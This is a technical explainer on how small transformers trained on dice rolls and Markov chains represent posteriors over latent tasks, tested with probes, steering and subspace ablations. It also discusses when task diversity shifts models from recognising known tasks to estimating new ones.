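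Position encodings, which tell a transformer where each token stands, make the first of these easy. Yan and colleagues used rotary encodings, which make attention scores depend on the distance between two positions. The model can still learn nearly equal weights in training, but nothing in the architecture enforces them. In any transformer with a residual stream, the latest roll also differs from the others because its own vector goes straight into the hidden state from which the model makes its forecast.

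A transformer language model with two or more layers can detect token order even without positional encodings. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains why with the sequences a, b, c and b, a, c. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. At the third position, the first layer of attention receives the same set of tokens in both sequences and gives the same output. But the first position receives only a in one sequence and only b in the other, so the second layer works from different vectors. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) likewise explains the effect by the restriction to earlier positions. Irie also cites a 2019 study of language models trained without encodings, in which the first layer attended mainly to the newest token and the second spread its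 attention evenly over the context, as a counting head would.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of positional encodings in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*. They trained four-layer transformers on coin flips, changing only the type of encoding, then shuffled the flips in a context 500 times and recorded how much the forecast varied. Without encodings, the variance was about $4\times10^{-16}$, which is zero up to rounding error. With four common types, including rotary, it was between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$. The largest of these corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.001 in the forecast probability.

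Chlon and colleagues overgeneralize when they conclude from this that order sensitivity comes from the encoding and not from the architecture. Their network pooled its hidden states in a way that makes order irrelevant whenever there are no encodings, so the design guaranteed the result of zero. By Irie's argument, an ordinary multilayer language model has no such guarantee.

They also prove a useful result about the cost of order sensitivity. Let $Q_g$ be the model's forecast for order $g$ of the same rolls, $\bar Q$ its average over orders, and $Q_B$ the Bayesian forecast, which is the same for all orders. Then

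$$\mathbb{E}_g\big[D(Q_B\,\|\,Q_g)\big]=D(Q_B\,\|\,\bar Q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0.$$

$J$ is the loss that averaging over orders would remove. In the example with double weight on the latest roll, the average extra loss on the thirteenth roll is 0.0069 bits, of which $J$ accounts for 0.0067. Nearly all of this extra loss therefore comes from the order of the rolls, but it is so small that training only weakly pushes the model to remove it.

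In the trained coin models, the extra loss over 200 flips averaged about 0.002 bits per flip across orders and was between 0.005 and 0.010 for the worst order tested. Chlon and colleagues attribute the gap to using a single order. But part of it must have another cause, because shuffling a sequence also changes the running counts. Even a model that ignores order would do better on some sequences than on others.

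In a simplified model where positional encodings affect the forecast through an average over positions, order effects have an upper bound that is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the context length. Quadrupling the number of flips therefore roughly halves the bound if the other constants stay fixed. Large pretrained models show much bigger order effects than these small models.

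### When more layers help

Raj and Reddy (2026), in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, ask what several layers can achieve that one layer can't. In their theory, each layer computes a few numbers for every token and averages them over the context. To compare models fairly, they fix the total number of averages, which a deep model spreads across its layers and a shallow model computes all at once. The deep model's one potential advantage is that its later layers can compute different averages depending on the results of earlier ones. Depth helps only if those results change which averages are worth computing next.

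They work this out for a task in which each context contains pairs of inputs and noisy outputs from an unknown linear rule. If the rule's coefficients have a Gaussian prior, the remaining uncertainty depends on which quantities the model measured and not on the results. Choosing all the measurements in advance therefore works just as well as choosing them one at a time, so one layer does as well as many. Their second prior arranges the possible rules as the leaves of a binary tree. Each measurement shows which branch to follow, so the next one needs to look only within that branch. For a tree with eight levels, they calculate that noise stops this step-by-step search after about 5.6 levels, compared with about 2.8 for a good set of measurements fixed in advance.

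Trained networks behaved largely as predicted. Under the Gaussian prior, deep and shallow models had about the same error. Under the tree prior, the deep model did better than the one-layer models and the best fixed strategy the researchers could compute, but worse than the step-by-step strategy. The researchers then took the settings that determine what each layer measures from a run on one rule and inserted them into a run on another. The error rose sharply if the two rules lay on distant branches and the replacement began in an early layer, but hardly rose if the rules were close or the replacement began in a late layer. This is good evidence that the later layers' measurements depended on the earlier results.

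The theory has restrictive assumptions. It replaces softmax attention with plain averaging, assumes a very long context with noise scaled to match, and measures squared error on a regression task. Raj and Reddy report that greater depth still helps with softmax attention, but the numerical predictions apply to the simplified model.

Dice meet one of the theory's conditions exactly, since the rolls are independent once the die is fixed. Extra layers are of little use for choosing what to measure, because the counts are a sufficient statistic and a layer with 128-number hidden states can collect them all at once. No result from an earlier layer could make a different measurement more informative. This holds whether the pool has three dice or a thousand.

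More layers can still help with the calculation that follows. To apply the pool rule, the network must multiply by the number of rolls, turn log odds into weights, mix the dice and take logarithms. Several feed-forward networks in succession may do this with fewer hidden units than one very wide network. Yan and colleagues prove that two more layers and a suitable output map are enough to approximate the pool rule's forecast if the hidden states at some layer already combine one vector per training die, weighted by the posterior, and further technical conditions hold. A trained model may use more or fewer layers.

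## What each layer holds in a model trained on dice

Yan and colleagues used the three-dice version of their six-layer model to test whether training produces hidden states that combine one vector per training die, each weighted by its die's posterior probability. The dice are equally likely, so each weight starts at 1/3.

### One vector for each die

Suppose we give the trained model many long sequences from one die and average its hidden states at a given layer. Part of this average is the same whichever die is rolling, and the rest is specific to the die. The specific part, in the limit of long context, is the die's task vector. If $h_t$ is the hidden state after $t$ rolls, the task vector of die $k$ is

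$$\theta_k=\lim_{t\to\infty}\big(\mathbb{E}[h_t\mid\text{die }k]-\mathbb{E}[h_t]\big),$$

where the second average runs over all three dice. Each layer has its own three task vectors.

Because real sequences are finite, the researchers estimated the vectors from a window of about 15 to 30 positions late in each sequence. By then the posterior has usually settled on one die. In the earlier example pool of a fair die, a die loaded on one and a die loaded on six, each roll of the fair die adds on average 0.35 bits of evidence for it over either loaded die. After 100 rolls, the odds in favor of the fair die over either loaded die are typically around $2^{35}$ to 1.

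Subtracting the overall average makes the three task vectors sum to zero. They therefore lie in a plane, the task subspace, and their tips form a triangle around the origin. A weighted average of the three vectors is a point in this triangle. Equal weights give the centre, and putting all the weight on one die gives that die's corner. With posterior probabilities as the weights, each posterior has its own point, unless the three tips lie on a line.

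If a model stored the posterior this way, the point would start at the centre and approach a corner as the rolls accumulate. With the example dice, a first roll of one changes the weights from 1/3 each to 0.22 for the fair die, 0.65 for the die loaded on one and 0.13 for the die loaded on six. If a two follows, the weights become 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11, so the point moves back a little from the corner for the die loaded on one. After the 12 rolls with counts (5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0), that die has a weight of 0.872 and the point is fairly close to its corner.

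### The four properties

Yan and colleagues break the idea down into four properties that they can test separately. Each is harder to satisfy than the one before.

The weakest is long-context stability. Let $\mu_{t,k,a}$ be the average hidden state at position $t$ when die $k$ is rolling and the latest roll was face $a$. Stability means that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h_t-\mu_{t,k,a}\|^2\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

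After many rolls, the hidden state depends only on the die and the latest face. If two long sequences from the same die both end in a four, they produce nearly the same hidden state, no matter how their earlier rolls differ.

Long-context decoupling adds that the die and the latest roll make separate contributions:

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\theta_k+\nu_a.$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average hidden state at position $t$, and $\nu_a$ is a vector for the latest face. The die's contribution does not depend on which face came up last.

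Finite-context interpolation concerns short contexts, when the die is still uncertain. The hidden state should then contain a mixture of the task vectors:

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_a,\qquad \beta_{t,k}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\beta_{t,k}=1.$$

This allows any non-negative mixing weights $\beta_{t,k}$ that sum to one. Bayesian posterior alignment requires them to match the posterior, $\beta_{t,k}\approx w_k$, where $w_k$ is the weight that the pool rule gives die $k$ after the same rolls.

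The two long-context properties are weak evidence that a model has recognised the die. A hidden state that recorded only how often each face had come up would also have both, because the frequencies from a given die approach that die's probabilities. Its average for each die would settle to a fixed point, and the researchers would find three task vectors even if the model had never compared the rolls with the dice it was trained on. The short-context properties distinguish recognising the die from only counting faces.

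### The figures for each layer

To test stability, the researchers sorted the hidden states at the last position into 18 groups, one for each combination of die and latest face. The share of variation within the groups, rather than between their averages, is the part that the die and the latest roll don't explain.

They tested decoupling by splitting the variation between groups further. One part comes from the die, another from the latest face, and the remainder is the interaction, which is whatever the sum of the two separate contributions misses. Both measures are close to zero at every layer, counting the layers from one:

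| Layer | Unexplained by die and latest roll | Interaction, as a share of the explained variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The latest roll's vector goes straight into the residual stream, and the measure counts it as explained. A hidden state that contained only the latest roll would leave no variation unexplained, so the low figure for the first layer doesn't mean that the model has recognised the die there.

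After 128 rolls, frequencies still vary between sequences from the same die. For typical dice drawn from the uniform Dirichlet distribution, this would account for roughly 7 per cent of the variation in the frequencies, and differences between the dice would account for the rest. In the model's last two layers, differences between the dice leave only 0.6 and 0.4 per cent of the variation in the hidden states unexplained. Unless the latest roll dominates those hidden states, this is too little for a plain record of frequencies. It is about what one would expect from a posterior, because a posterior stops changing once it has settled on a die, even if the frequencies keep fluctuating.

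The unexplained share rises until the third layer and then falls. Plausibly, the early and middle layers still contain running frequencies, which later layers convert into weights on the three dice. The figures alone can't confirm this, because the total variation also changes from layer to layer. The unexplained share is larger at earlier positions, where the rolls have not yet identified the die, and generally smaller in the later layers.

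Yan and colleagues make their general claims about a middle band of layers, which for dice runs from the second to the fifth. They centre the band on the layer where the task subspace explains the largest share of the variation in new sequences from the training dice. At first they chose the band partly by where their interventions worked best, which risks favouring the desired result. They later fixed the bands in advance and repeated the affected experiments, which use models trained on many dice, with new random seeds, and the main effects remained. The choice of band hardly affects the three-dice figures above, since they cover all six layers.

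### Weights that follow the posterior

To get the mixing weights for a hidden state, the researchers subtract the average for that position and find the nearest point in the plane of the task vectors. This gives three coefficients that sum to one but may be negative, so the researchers replace them with the nearest set of non-negative weights. They then compare these weights with the exact posterior calculated from the same rolls.

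For the dice model, the mixture of task vectors accounted for nearly all the variation at most layers and positions. The weights at a middle layer closely followed the posterior as the rolls accumulated, and those at the sixth layer followed it even more closely. At the fourth layer, the weights matched the posterior even without the second step, which forces them to be non-negative, so that constraint didn't create the match.

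This result can distinguish a posterior from a record of frequencies. If a hidden state stored the six frequencies without distorting the distances between them, the first step would give coefficients of 0.69 for the fair die, 0.68 for the die loaded on one and −0.36 for the die loaded on six after the example's 12 rolls. The second step would turn these into 0.51, 0.49 and 0, whereas the true posterior is 0.13, 0.87 and 0.0003. A simple record of frequencies would therefore fail the test in many individual sequences, even though it would pass both long-context tests.

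Averages over many sequences are less useful for distinguishing the posterior from the count rule's forecast. If the hidden state stored that forecast, the average coefficient for the true die would also climb smoothly from 1/3 towards 1, reaching 0.78 after 12 rolls. The researchers also plotted the 10th to 90th percentile range for both the weights and the posterior, which helps because it shows how much individual sequences vary around the average.

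The result might also depend on how the researchers estimated the task vectors. They checked this on a model trained on Markov chains and recovered the same vectors without telling the method which chain had produced each sequence. They separated the hidden states by the latest token, reduced them to their main directions of variation, and used a clustering algorithm to find three clusters. Each cluster contained sequences from a single chain. Random vectors of the same length did not reproduce the match with the posterior. The researchers did not run this check on the dice model, but its hidden states have a simpler structure, so a different result would be surprising.

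### Steering the forecast

The weights match the posterior, but the model might not use them in its forecast. To test whether it does, Yan and colleagues overwrote the hidden state's position in the triangle and then ran the remaining layers.

For each position in the sequence they drew three random target weights $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3$ that sum to one. If $P$ is the projection onto the task subspace, the new hidden state is

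$$h_t^{\text{new}}=\mu_t+\sum_k\alpha_k\,\theta_k+(I-P)(h_t-\mu_t).$$

The middle term places the hidden state at the chosen point in the triangle. The last term preserves everything outside the plane, including any other information about the actual rolls. If the later layers read the posterior from the plane, the model should predict as though the target weights were its posterior.

Suppose the target weights for the example dice are 0.40 for the fair die, 0.35 for the die loaded on one and 0.25 for the die loaded on six. The forecast should then give face one a probability of 0.267, face six 0.227 and each other face 0.127, whatever rolls the model has received. Across random targets in the real experiment, the average KL divergence from the target forecast was 0.11 without steering and 0.03 with it.

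This is good evidence that the later layers use the component in the plane. But about a quarter of the original divergence remains, so the component doesn't fully determine the forecast. The researchers left the rest of the hidden state unchanged, and it may contain information about the true rolls that conflicts with the target. The later layers may also respond imperfectly to combinations that rarely occur in normal use, such as an even mixture of three dice after 100 rolls.

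A simpler mechanism could produce part of this effect. The later layers might pick the die with the largest weight and forecast as if it were certainly the right one. For the target above, this rule would choose the fair die and give every face a probability of 1/6, which is 0.08 bits worse than the mixture. The researchers calculated this rule's forecasts directly from the true dice, so they contained no errors from a trained network. The forecasts matched the target near the corners of the triangle but became much worse towards the middle. The steered dice model had a low error throughout, which rules out picking a single die as an explanation.

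In the Markov-chain model, steering the forecast accurately requires the correct corners of the triangle, not just any push within the plane. Steering with the correct corners reduced the divergence from 0.23 to 0.06. Rotating the triangle by 60 degrees within the same plane reduced it only to 0.11, and assigning all three corners to the wrong chains reduced it only to 0.20. Random vectors of the same length hardly changed it.

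### A stored statistic or a prepared forecast

Based on these results, the middle layers could be described as storing what the model has inferred about the die, and the last layers as turning it into a forecast. Yan and colleagues tentatively propose three similar stages for their models in general, in which early layers collect statistics that all forecasts need, middle layers hold the completed summary of the context, and the last layers re-encode it for the output. The dice experiment is a poor test for distinguishing the last two stages, because what the model should infer about the die is almost the same as what it should forecast.

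The simplest case is a model that follows the count rule. The forecast for face $a$ is $q_a=(n_a+1)/(t+6)$, so at a fixed position

$$n_a=(t+6)\,q_a-1.$$

After 12 rolls, a count of five, a frequency of 5/12 and a forecast of 6/18 are the same information on different scales. A linear probe can rescale and shift its output, so if it can read one of these quantities from the hidden states, it can read the other two equally well. A probe for counts would be just as accurate if the layer had already computed the forecast, so high accuracy doesn't show that the layer stores counts.

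The pool rule changes the details. Its posterior weights are not a linear function of the counts, which is why the comparison with a record of frequencies was informative. But the forecast is a weighted average of the dice, and for three dice the weights can usually be recovered from it linearly. For the example pool,

$$w_{\text{fair}}=\tfrac{15}{4}\,(0.6-q_1-q_6),\qquad w_{\text{one}}-w_{\text{six}}=\tfrac{5}{2}\,(q_1-q_6).$$

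Putting the forecasts after the 12 rolls, 0.457 for a one and 0.109 for a six, into the first equation gives the correct weight for the fair die, 0.128. A hidden state that matches the posterior weights therefore also matches the forecast. Posterior alignment supports the pool rule over a plain record of frequencies, but it doesn't show whether a layer contains the weights on the dice or the six probabilities that follow from them.

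The small interaction in the last layer also doesn't settle whether that layer stores the die in the same form as the middle layers do. Once the die is known, the forecast doesn't depend on the latest face, so a layer that had converted everything into a forecast would still show almost no interaction. In a Markov chain, the right forecast depends on the combination of the latest token and the chain, and there the interaction reaches 0.51 in the last layer.

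To investigate this conversion directly in the Markov-chain model, the researchers predicted the hidden states from the identity of the chain, the latest token and the model's output logits, and measured what each contributed beyond the other two. The logits' separate contribution grew from about 0.05 in the first layers to 0.86 in the last. The same regression would be of little use for dice, because after a long context the die determines the logits almost completely and their contributions can't be separated.

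A result from models that Yan and colleagues trained on many dice is similarly ambiguous. In the directions most important for new dice, the latest roll was easiest to read in early layers, while face frequencies became easier to read with depth. The researchers measured the frequencies as logarithms, after adding half a roll to each face's count. These values are almost exactly the logits that the count rule requires, so they would become easier to read with depth whether the later layers were storing frequencies or preparing the output.

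Some differences remain that a careful probe could use. The model's output logits are logarithms of the forecast, and averaging logarithms gives a different result from averaging probabilities. If the posterior is split evenly between the die loaded on one and the die loaded on six, the correct forecast gives each of those faces a probability of 0.30, while averaging the logarithms and rescaling gives 0.264. The two forecasts differ by only 0.015 bits, so a probe would need to be very precise to tell which average a hidden state follows.

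Comparing positions helps separate counts from frequencies and forecasts. If the example grows from 12 rolls to 120 in the same proportions, the count of ones grows tenfold, while their frequency stays the same and the count rule's forecast for a one rises by only about a fifth. But frequencies and forecasts become harder to tell apart as the context gets longer.

A better approach is to look for information about the rolls that the forecast doesn't need. The counts after a given number of rolls have five degrees of freedom, while the posterior over three dice has only two. In the example pool, swapping a two for a four leaves the forecast unchanged. If the swap still affected the last layer after a long context, that layer would contain more than a prepared forecast. Any such trace must be small, because the unexplained variation at the sixth layer leaves at most 0.4 per cent for all the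 details of the earlier rolls together. It could still be readable, but only a probe aimed at it would show whether it exists.

Steering tests whether the model uses what a layer holds, but it has the same ambiguity. Replacing what the layer holds changes the output in the same way whether the layer holds weights on the dice, which later layers use to calculate the forecast, or already holds the forecast itself. The drop from 0.11 to 0.03 is therefore evidence that later layers use this part of the hidden state, but it doesn't show how far the calculation had progressed when the researchers intervened.

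### Information that a model contains but doesn't use

Without an intervention, even a perfect probe may be misleading. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, found a clear example in transformers trained on arithmetic. Each prompt contains a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, and the model must give the corresponding digit of $N$ written in base $B$. The answer is

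$$\left\lfloor\frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor\bmod B.$$

With $D=1$ in base ten, the formula gives the tens digit of 345. Dividing 345 by ten gives 34.5, which rounds down to 34, and the remainder after dividing 34 by ten is 4. Because these steps follow an order, a researcher might expect to find their intermediate results in successive layers.

The three ten-layer models averaged 99.83 per cent accuracy on combinations of number and base that were absent from training. Linear probes seemed to confirm the expected calculation. At the position of the token for $D$, the probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96 per cent of the variation in $N/B^D$, both before and after rounding. Predicting those quotients directly from the raw values of $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained only 50 per cent of their variation.

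Darade and Thorat then tested what information the positions that produce the answer take from the position of $D$. They replaced the vectors that attention reads at the position of $D$ with vectors from a different prompt. Using a prompt with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed the answer, although it should have if the answer depended on the quotient stored there. When the other prompt had a different $D$, the model gave that prompt's answer 99.84 per cent of the time. The quotient was readable at the position of $D$, but the model used only the digit position from there to produce the answer.

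This conclusion covers only one route through the network, so the model could still calculate a quotient elsewhere. A search for a small set of attention routes that could do most of the task found largely separate paths for $N$, $B$ and $D$, which met at the output positions. That makes a staged calculation before the output less likely, but other sets of routes might also work.

The probes also read the intermediate quantities well from untrained networks, sometimes nearly as well as after training. The same could easily happen with dice, because attention weights are often close to equal at the start of training, and equal attention averages the vectors of the rolls. With only six faces and 128 numbers in each hidden state, a probe could probably read the frequencies before the model had learned anything. Experimenters therefore need to run the probe on an untrained network for comparison,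 and to intervene on the trained model to test whether it uses the frequencies.

An informal experiment posted on a forum in June 2026 offers weaker evidence on the related question of which information a model retains. Before training several small models, the researcher publicly predicted that their hidden states would lack information not needed for the next token. The prediction failed in both tests. In a maze task, where the next step depends on the current cell and the goal, a probe still identified the starting cell 20 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent in an untrained model. In web-server logs, a probe recovered a running count of large responses better from the trained model than from an untrained one, even after the researcher controlled for position. These were toy models, and the researcher had to judge which information the next token required, which is uncertain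 for the logs because a running count of past responses may well help to predict the next one.

The dice model also holds readable information that has limited use. The additive formula gives the latest roll a separate vector, $\nu_a$, although the best forecast depends on that roll only through the posterior. The vector is needed in the early layers so that later positions can read which face was rolled. No attention follows the sixth layer, so whatever remains of the vector there can affect only the forecast at its own position, where it is not useful.

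## Recognising a known die and estimating a new one

A single Bayesian predictor can both recognise known dice and estimate new ones. Suppose that the three example dice (fair, loaded on one and loaded on six) each have a prior probability of 0.3, and that the remaining 0.1 belongs to a new die drawn from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. The best forecast is an average of the three dice's probabilities and the count rule's forecast, weighted by the posterior probability of each die. After the 12 rolls with counts (5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0), the new die has a posterior probability of only 0.04, so the forecast is almost the same as the pool rule's. If the rolls continue in the same proportions up to 120, the odds are about 600,000 to 1 in favour of a new die, because all three known dice are very unlikely to produce 30 twos and no six, and the forecast is then almost the same as the count rule's.

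A trained model has no such prior built in, and its training data never fully justify one. Any real training pool is finite, so the pool rule over all the training dice always gives the lowest training loss. A model that learns to estimate new dice has a slightly higher training loss, and only an experiment can show whether a model will learn to do so.

### Three common dice and many rare ones

Yan and colleagues trained their dice model on a pool in which three major dice produced 90 per cent of the sequences and up to 1,024 minor dice shared the other 10 per cent. For each number of minor dice, they tested the model on unseen dice, which they drew afresh from the same Dirichlet distribution for every batch.

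With 1,024 minor dice, each major die produces about 1.15 million of the 3.84 million training sequences, while each minor die produces about 375. Memorising the minor dice also becomes less useful as their number grows. Over 128 rolls, a predictor with no prior information about the die loses about ten bits more, on average, than one given its probabilities. With 16 minor dice, identifying the right one adds at most four bits of loss, so memorising them reduces the loss by about six bits on each minor sequence. With 1,024, the model would have to store 64 times as many dice, and most of that reduction would disappear because many of the dice are too similar to tell apart in 128 rolls.

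The log ratio of KL divergences was negative early in training and for small pools, which means the model was closer to the pool rule. For large pools, the ratio became positive later in training as the model moved closer to the count rule, and this switch came earlier when there were more minor dice. Models in the positive region also had low or falling loss on unseen dice, so they had learned to estimate new dice rather than just following the pool rule badly.

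### More dice or less data for each

Adding minor dice to a fixed 10 per cent share changes two things at once. The model has more dice to remember, and it gets fewer sequences from each. Yan and colleagues separated these effects in the Markov-chain version of the experiment, where each latent is a table of transition probabilities instead of a die. They ran one series with the usual 10 per cent share, and another in which the total share grew with the number of minor chains, so that each chain kept the same amount of data. The final log ratios were:

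| Minor chains | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10 per cent share | −4.15 | −2.99 | −1.45 | +0.90 |
| Fixed data per chain | −1.28 | −1.63 | −1.45 | −0.56 |

With the data per chain held constant, the model stayed closer to the pool rule throughout. Enlarging the model by lengthening its hidden states from 32 numbers to 512 also moved the switch from about 32 minor chains to nearly 400, although the switch never disappeared.

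Yan and colleagues conclude that the shrinking data per chain drives the switch and that model size only changes where it occurs, but this goes a little too far. They also trained a model on 1,024 minor chains with 80 per cent of the data, and it switched to the count rule's counterpart, with a log ratio of +1.75. Each minor chain had as much data as it would in a pool of 128 with the usual 10 per cent share, and a pool of that size would fall just short of the switch in the fixed-share series. Because the outcomes differ for the same amount of data per chain, either the number of chains or the smaller share left for the major chains must also matter. The researchers did not run these controls on dice, but the sources are similar enough that the main result probably carries over.

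### The same shift in regression

The best-known evidence that task diversity changes a model's strategy comes from linear regression. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of input-output pairs. Each input is a list of eight numbers, and each output is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The vector of eight weights is the latent, like the probabilities of a die, and training draws it from a fixed list. One ideal predictor averages over the weight vectors on that list, as the pool rule does for dice. The other is ridge regression, a standard estimation method that here amounts to assuming a Gaussian prior over all possible weight vectors. It corresponds to the count rule.

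With up to about 64 weight vectors in training, the transformer matched the predictor that knows the list, and it did poorly on new vectors. With more vectors, it moved towards ridge regression and did much better than the list-based predictor on new vectors, though its training loss was slightly higher. Raventós and colleagues then increased the amount of data while keeping the list the same. More data moved the model towards the list-based predictor when the list was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, and towards ridge regression when it was above. Larger models had higher thresholds, which agrees with the effect of model size in the Markov-chain experiment.

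Yan and colleagues describe their results as consistent with this threshold, but they are consistent only below it. If retrieval fails for lack of data per task, more data should always favour retrieval, yet above the threshold it did the opposite. The regression runs may have been too short for the model to memorise so many vectors, but in a smaller model whose threshold was near 2,900 vectors, quadrupling the training time to two million steps made little difference to the pattern.

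Other papers study the same competition. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (2024) analyses it mathematically in a simplified transformer, and measures diversity as the number of training tasks divided by their dimension. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) calls the two ideal predictors memorising and generalising, and credits Kirsch and colleagues with first demonstrating the diversity effect. It treats this effect and the temporary appearance of the generalising strategy during training as the two main phenomena to explain.

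### Strategies that appear and then fade

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied that temporary appearance by training two-layer transformers on lists of 1 to 32,768 weight vectors. For lists of intermediate length, the models first moved towards ridge regression, so their loss on new vectors fell, and later moved towards the list-based predictor, so it rose again. The researchers could see this shift using principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation and did not require either ideal predictor as an input. They applied it to the outputs of all the models at all stages of training, and one of the two leading directions matched the difference between the two predictors.

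Carroll and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity that changes during training. Ridge regression is the same calculation however long the list is, whereas the list-based predictor has to store every vector. In the theory of Bayesian model selection they use, the penalty for inaccuracy grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the penalty for complexity grows only with the logarithm of that amount. A simple solution can therefore be favoured early in training and a more accurate, complex one later. Estimates of the models' complexity during training supported this account.

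Other explanations focus on speed. Carroll and colleagues describe a model by Nguyen and Reddy in which the network acquires in-context learning faster than it memorises, and can later lose it under a suitable penalty on the in-context mechanism. They also cite work on Markov chains by Park, Lubana and Tanaka as an observation of temporary strategies. The explanations based on speed and simplicity are compatible, because a simple solution could well be faster to learn.

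The dice model seems to do the reverse, because it is closer to the pool rule early in training and to the count rule late. The difference probably comes from the unequal pool. The regression experiments used every weight vector equally often, but here three dice account for 90 per cent of the rolls, so a model can learn those three quickly, before it has a good method for the rest. If so, it would memorise the minor dice last, if at all. Results on longer training support this. When Yan and colleagues extended training from 30,000 to 100,000 steps on Markov chains with eight symbols, the switch moved to pools with about 2.3 times as many minor chains. The studies therefore agree that small pools favour retrieval, that larger models can retrieve from larger pools, and that longer training tends to favour retrieval at intermediate diversity.

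### Where the hidden states for unseen dice lie

Models that follow the count rule for new dice also represent them differently. Yan and colleagues measured how much of the average hidden state for an unseen die lies in the task subspace, the plane of the three major dice's task vectors. Early in training, this share was high for every pool size. It later fell close to zero in models with many minor dice but stayed high in models with few.

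In a model without minor dice, the hidden states for unseen dice stayed in or near the triangle of task vectors, so the model represented a new die roughly as a mixture of the dice it knew. With 1,024 minor dice, sequences from the major dice still moved to their corners as the rolls accumulated, but the hidden states for unseen dice ended up far outside the triangle, with most of their length perpendicular to its plane. If a hidden state is five units from the plane and its projection is one unit from the centre, 1/26 of its squared length, or about 4 per cent, is in the plane.

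Some departure from the plane is to be expected. Two coordinates can't smoothly represent a die's five free parameters. Yan and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about how far the hidden states must move from the task subspace, after allowing for the latest roll:

$$\text{largest distance}\;\ge\;\frac{c-\delta}{L}-\frac{C}{2^{d_0/k_\star}-1}.$$

Here $d_0$ is the number of independent ways the forecast can vary, and $k_\star$ is the dimension of the task subspace. The constant $c$ reflects how much the dice differ, $\delta$ is the largest error in the forecasts, $L$ limits how fast the forecast changes as the hidden state moves, and $C$ is the spread of the hidden states. If $d_0$ is much larger than $k_\star$, the last term almost vanishes and the bound is useful.

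For dice, $d_0=5$ and $k_\star=2$, so the divisor is $2^{2.5}-1\approx4.7$. The last term then always exceeds the first. The hidden states need a minimum spread to give different forecasts for different dice, and the theorem's definitions imply $C\ge(8c-2\delta)/L$. Dividing by 4.7 gives at least $(1.7c-0.4\delta)/L$, which is more than $(c-\delta)/L$. The theorem's lower bound on the distance is therefore negative, so it doesn't constrain the distance. A more general version in the paper's appendix can give a positive bound for dice, but at most about 2 per cent of the hidden states' spread. Neither version implies that the departure should be perpendicular, so the evidence for separate subspaces in the dice model is experimental.

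### Disabling one ability at a time

If the model recognises major dice with the task subspace and estimates new ones with other directions, damaging one set of directions should leave the other ability mostly intact. Yan and colleagues first suppressed the task subspace. With $P$ as the projection onto it, they changed each hidden state at a given layer to

$$h_t^{\text{new}}=h_t-\gamma\,P\,h_t,\qquad \gamma=1.5.$$

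They then looked for the directions that matter for new dice by searching for the six whose suppression most increased the loss on minor dice, this time with $\gamma=2.5$. They considered only directions perpendicular to the task subspace and to most of the directions that encode the latest face. The search used no sequences from major or unseen dice. Minor dice were a reasonable substitute for unseen ones because the model had too few sequences from each to memorise it easily.

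The researchers expressed the damage as a percentage of the in-context gain, which is the total reduction in loss that the model achieves by using the context. The averages over the second to fifth layers were:

| Suppressed directions | Loss on major dice | Loss on unseen dice |
|---|---|---|
| Task subspace | +211.1% | +12.1% |
| Six directions found by the search | +4.0% | +95.8% |

Suppressing random sets of six directions with the same $\gamma$ reduced performance by only 2.9 per cent. Each of the two changes thus disabled one ability and left the other largely intact. This is much stronger evidence than the position of the hidden states alone.

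A loss of 100 per cent means that the model predicts as badly as it would without any context. The loss exceeds 100 per cent when the model infers the wrong thing from the context and predicts even worse. Setting $\gamma=1$ would remove the component in the plane, while $\gamma=1.5$ subtracts 1.5 times the component and so reverses its direction.

The example dice show how large the effect can be. After a long run of rolls from the die loaded on one, the hidden state is at that die's corner, $\theta_{\text{one}}$. Subtracting 1.5 times this vector leaves $-\tfrac12\theta_{\text{one}}$. Because the three task vectors sum to zero, this is the same point as

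$$\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{fair}}+\tfrac12\,\theta_{\text{six}}.$$

Later layers would therefore receive a posterior that gives the true die zero probability and each of the other two a probability of one half. If they then follow the pool rule, the average loss over the three dice rises by about 257 per cent of the in-context gain. With $\gamma=1$, the hidden state would move to the centre of the triangle, the forecast would be the same as before the first roll, and the loss would rise by exactly 100 per cent of that gain.

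The 211.1 per cent therefore shows that the model depends on the task subspace, but its size partly reflects the choice of $\gamma$. It also varies between runs, averaging 177.0 per cent in the repeat with fixed layers and new random seeds. The 95.8 per cent for unseen dice also comes from an exaggerated subtraction, so simply removing the six directions might have a smaller effect. The choice of $\gamma$ does not affect the contrast with random directions, because both subtractions used the same value.

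The separation also does not hold at the last layer. Suppressing the six directions found there removes about 80 per cent of the gain on major dice, compared with about 1 to 21 per cent at each of the first five layers. By the last layer, the hidden state has to contain the forecast, whichever rule produced it, so the directions that matter for new dice also matter for major dice.

### What the six directions encode

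Yan and colleagues tried to predict the hidden states' components along the six directions from the latest face, the position in the sequence, and the logarithms of the face frequencies. Together, these three predictors explained between 83 and 94 per cent of the variation at every layer. At the first layer, the latest face alone explained about 81 per cent and the frequencies about 35 per cent. By the sixth layer, the latest face explained only 14 per cent and the frequencies 88 per cent. These percentages overlap because the latest face is also counted in the frequencies.

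We would expect this pattern from a circuit that first reads each face and then accumulates the counts. The six directions contain what the count rule needs, whether the later layers store frequencies or a nearly finished forecast. The task subspace has only two dimensions, so it can't contain all of this information.

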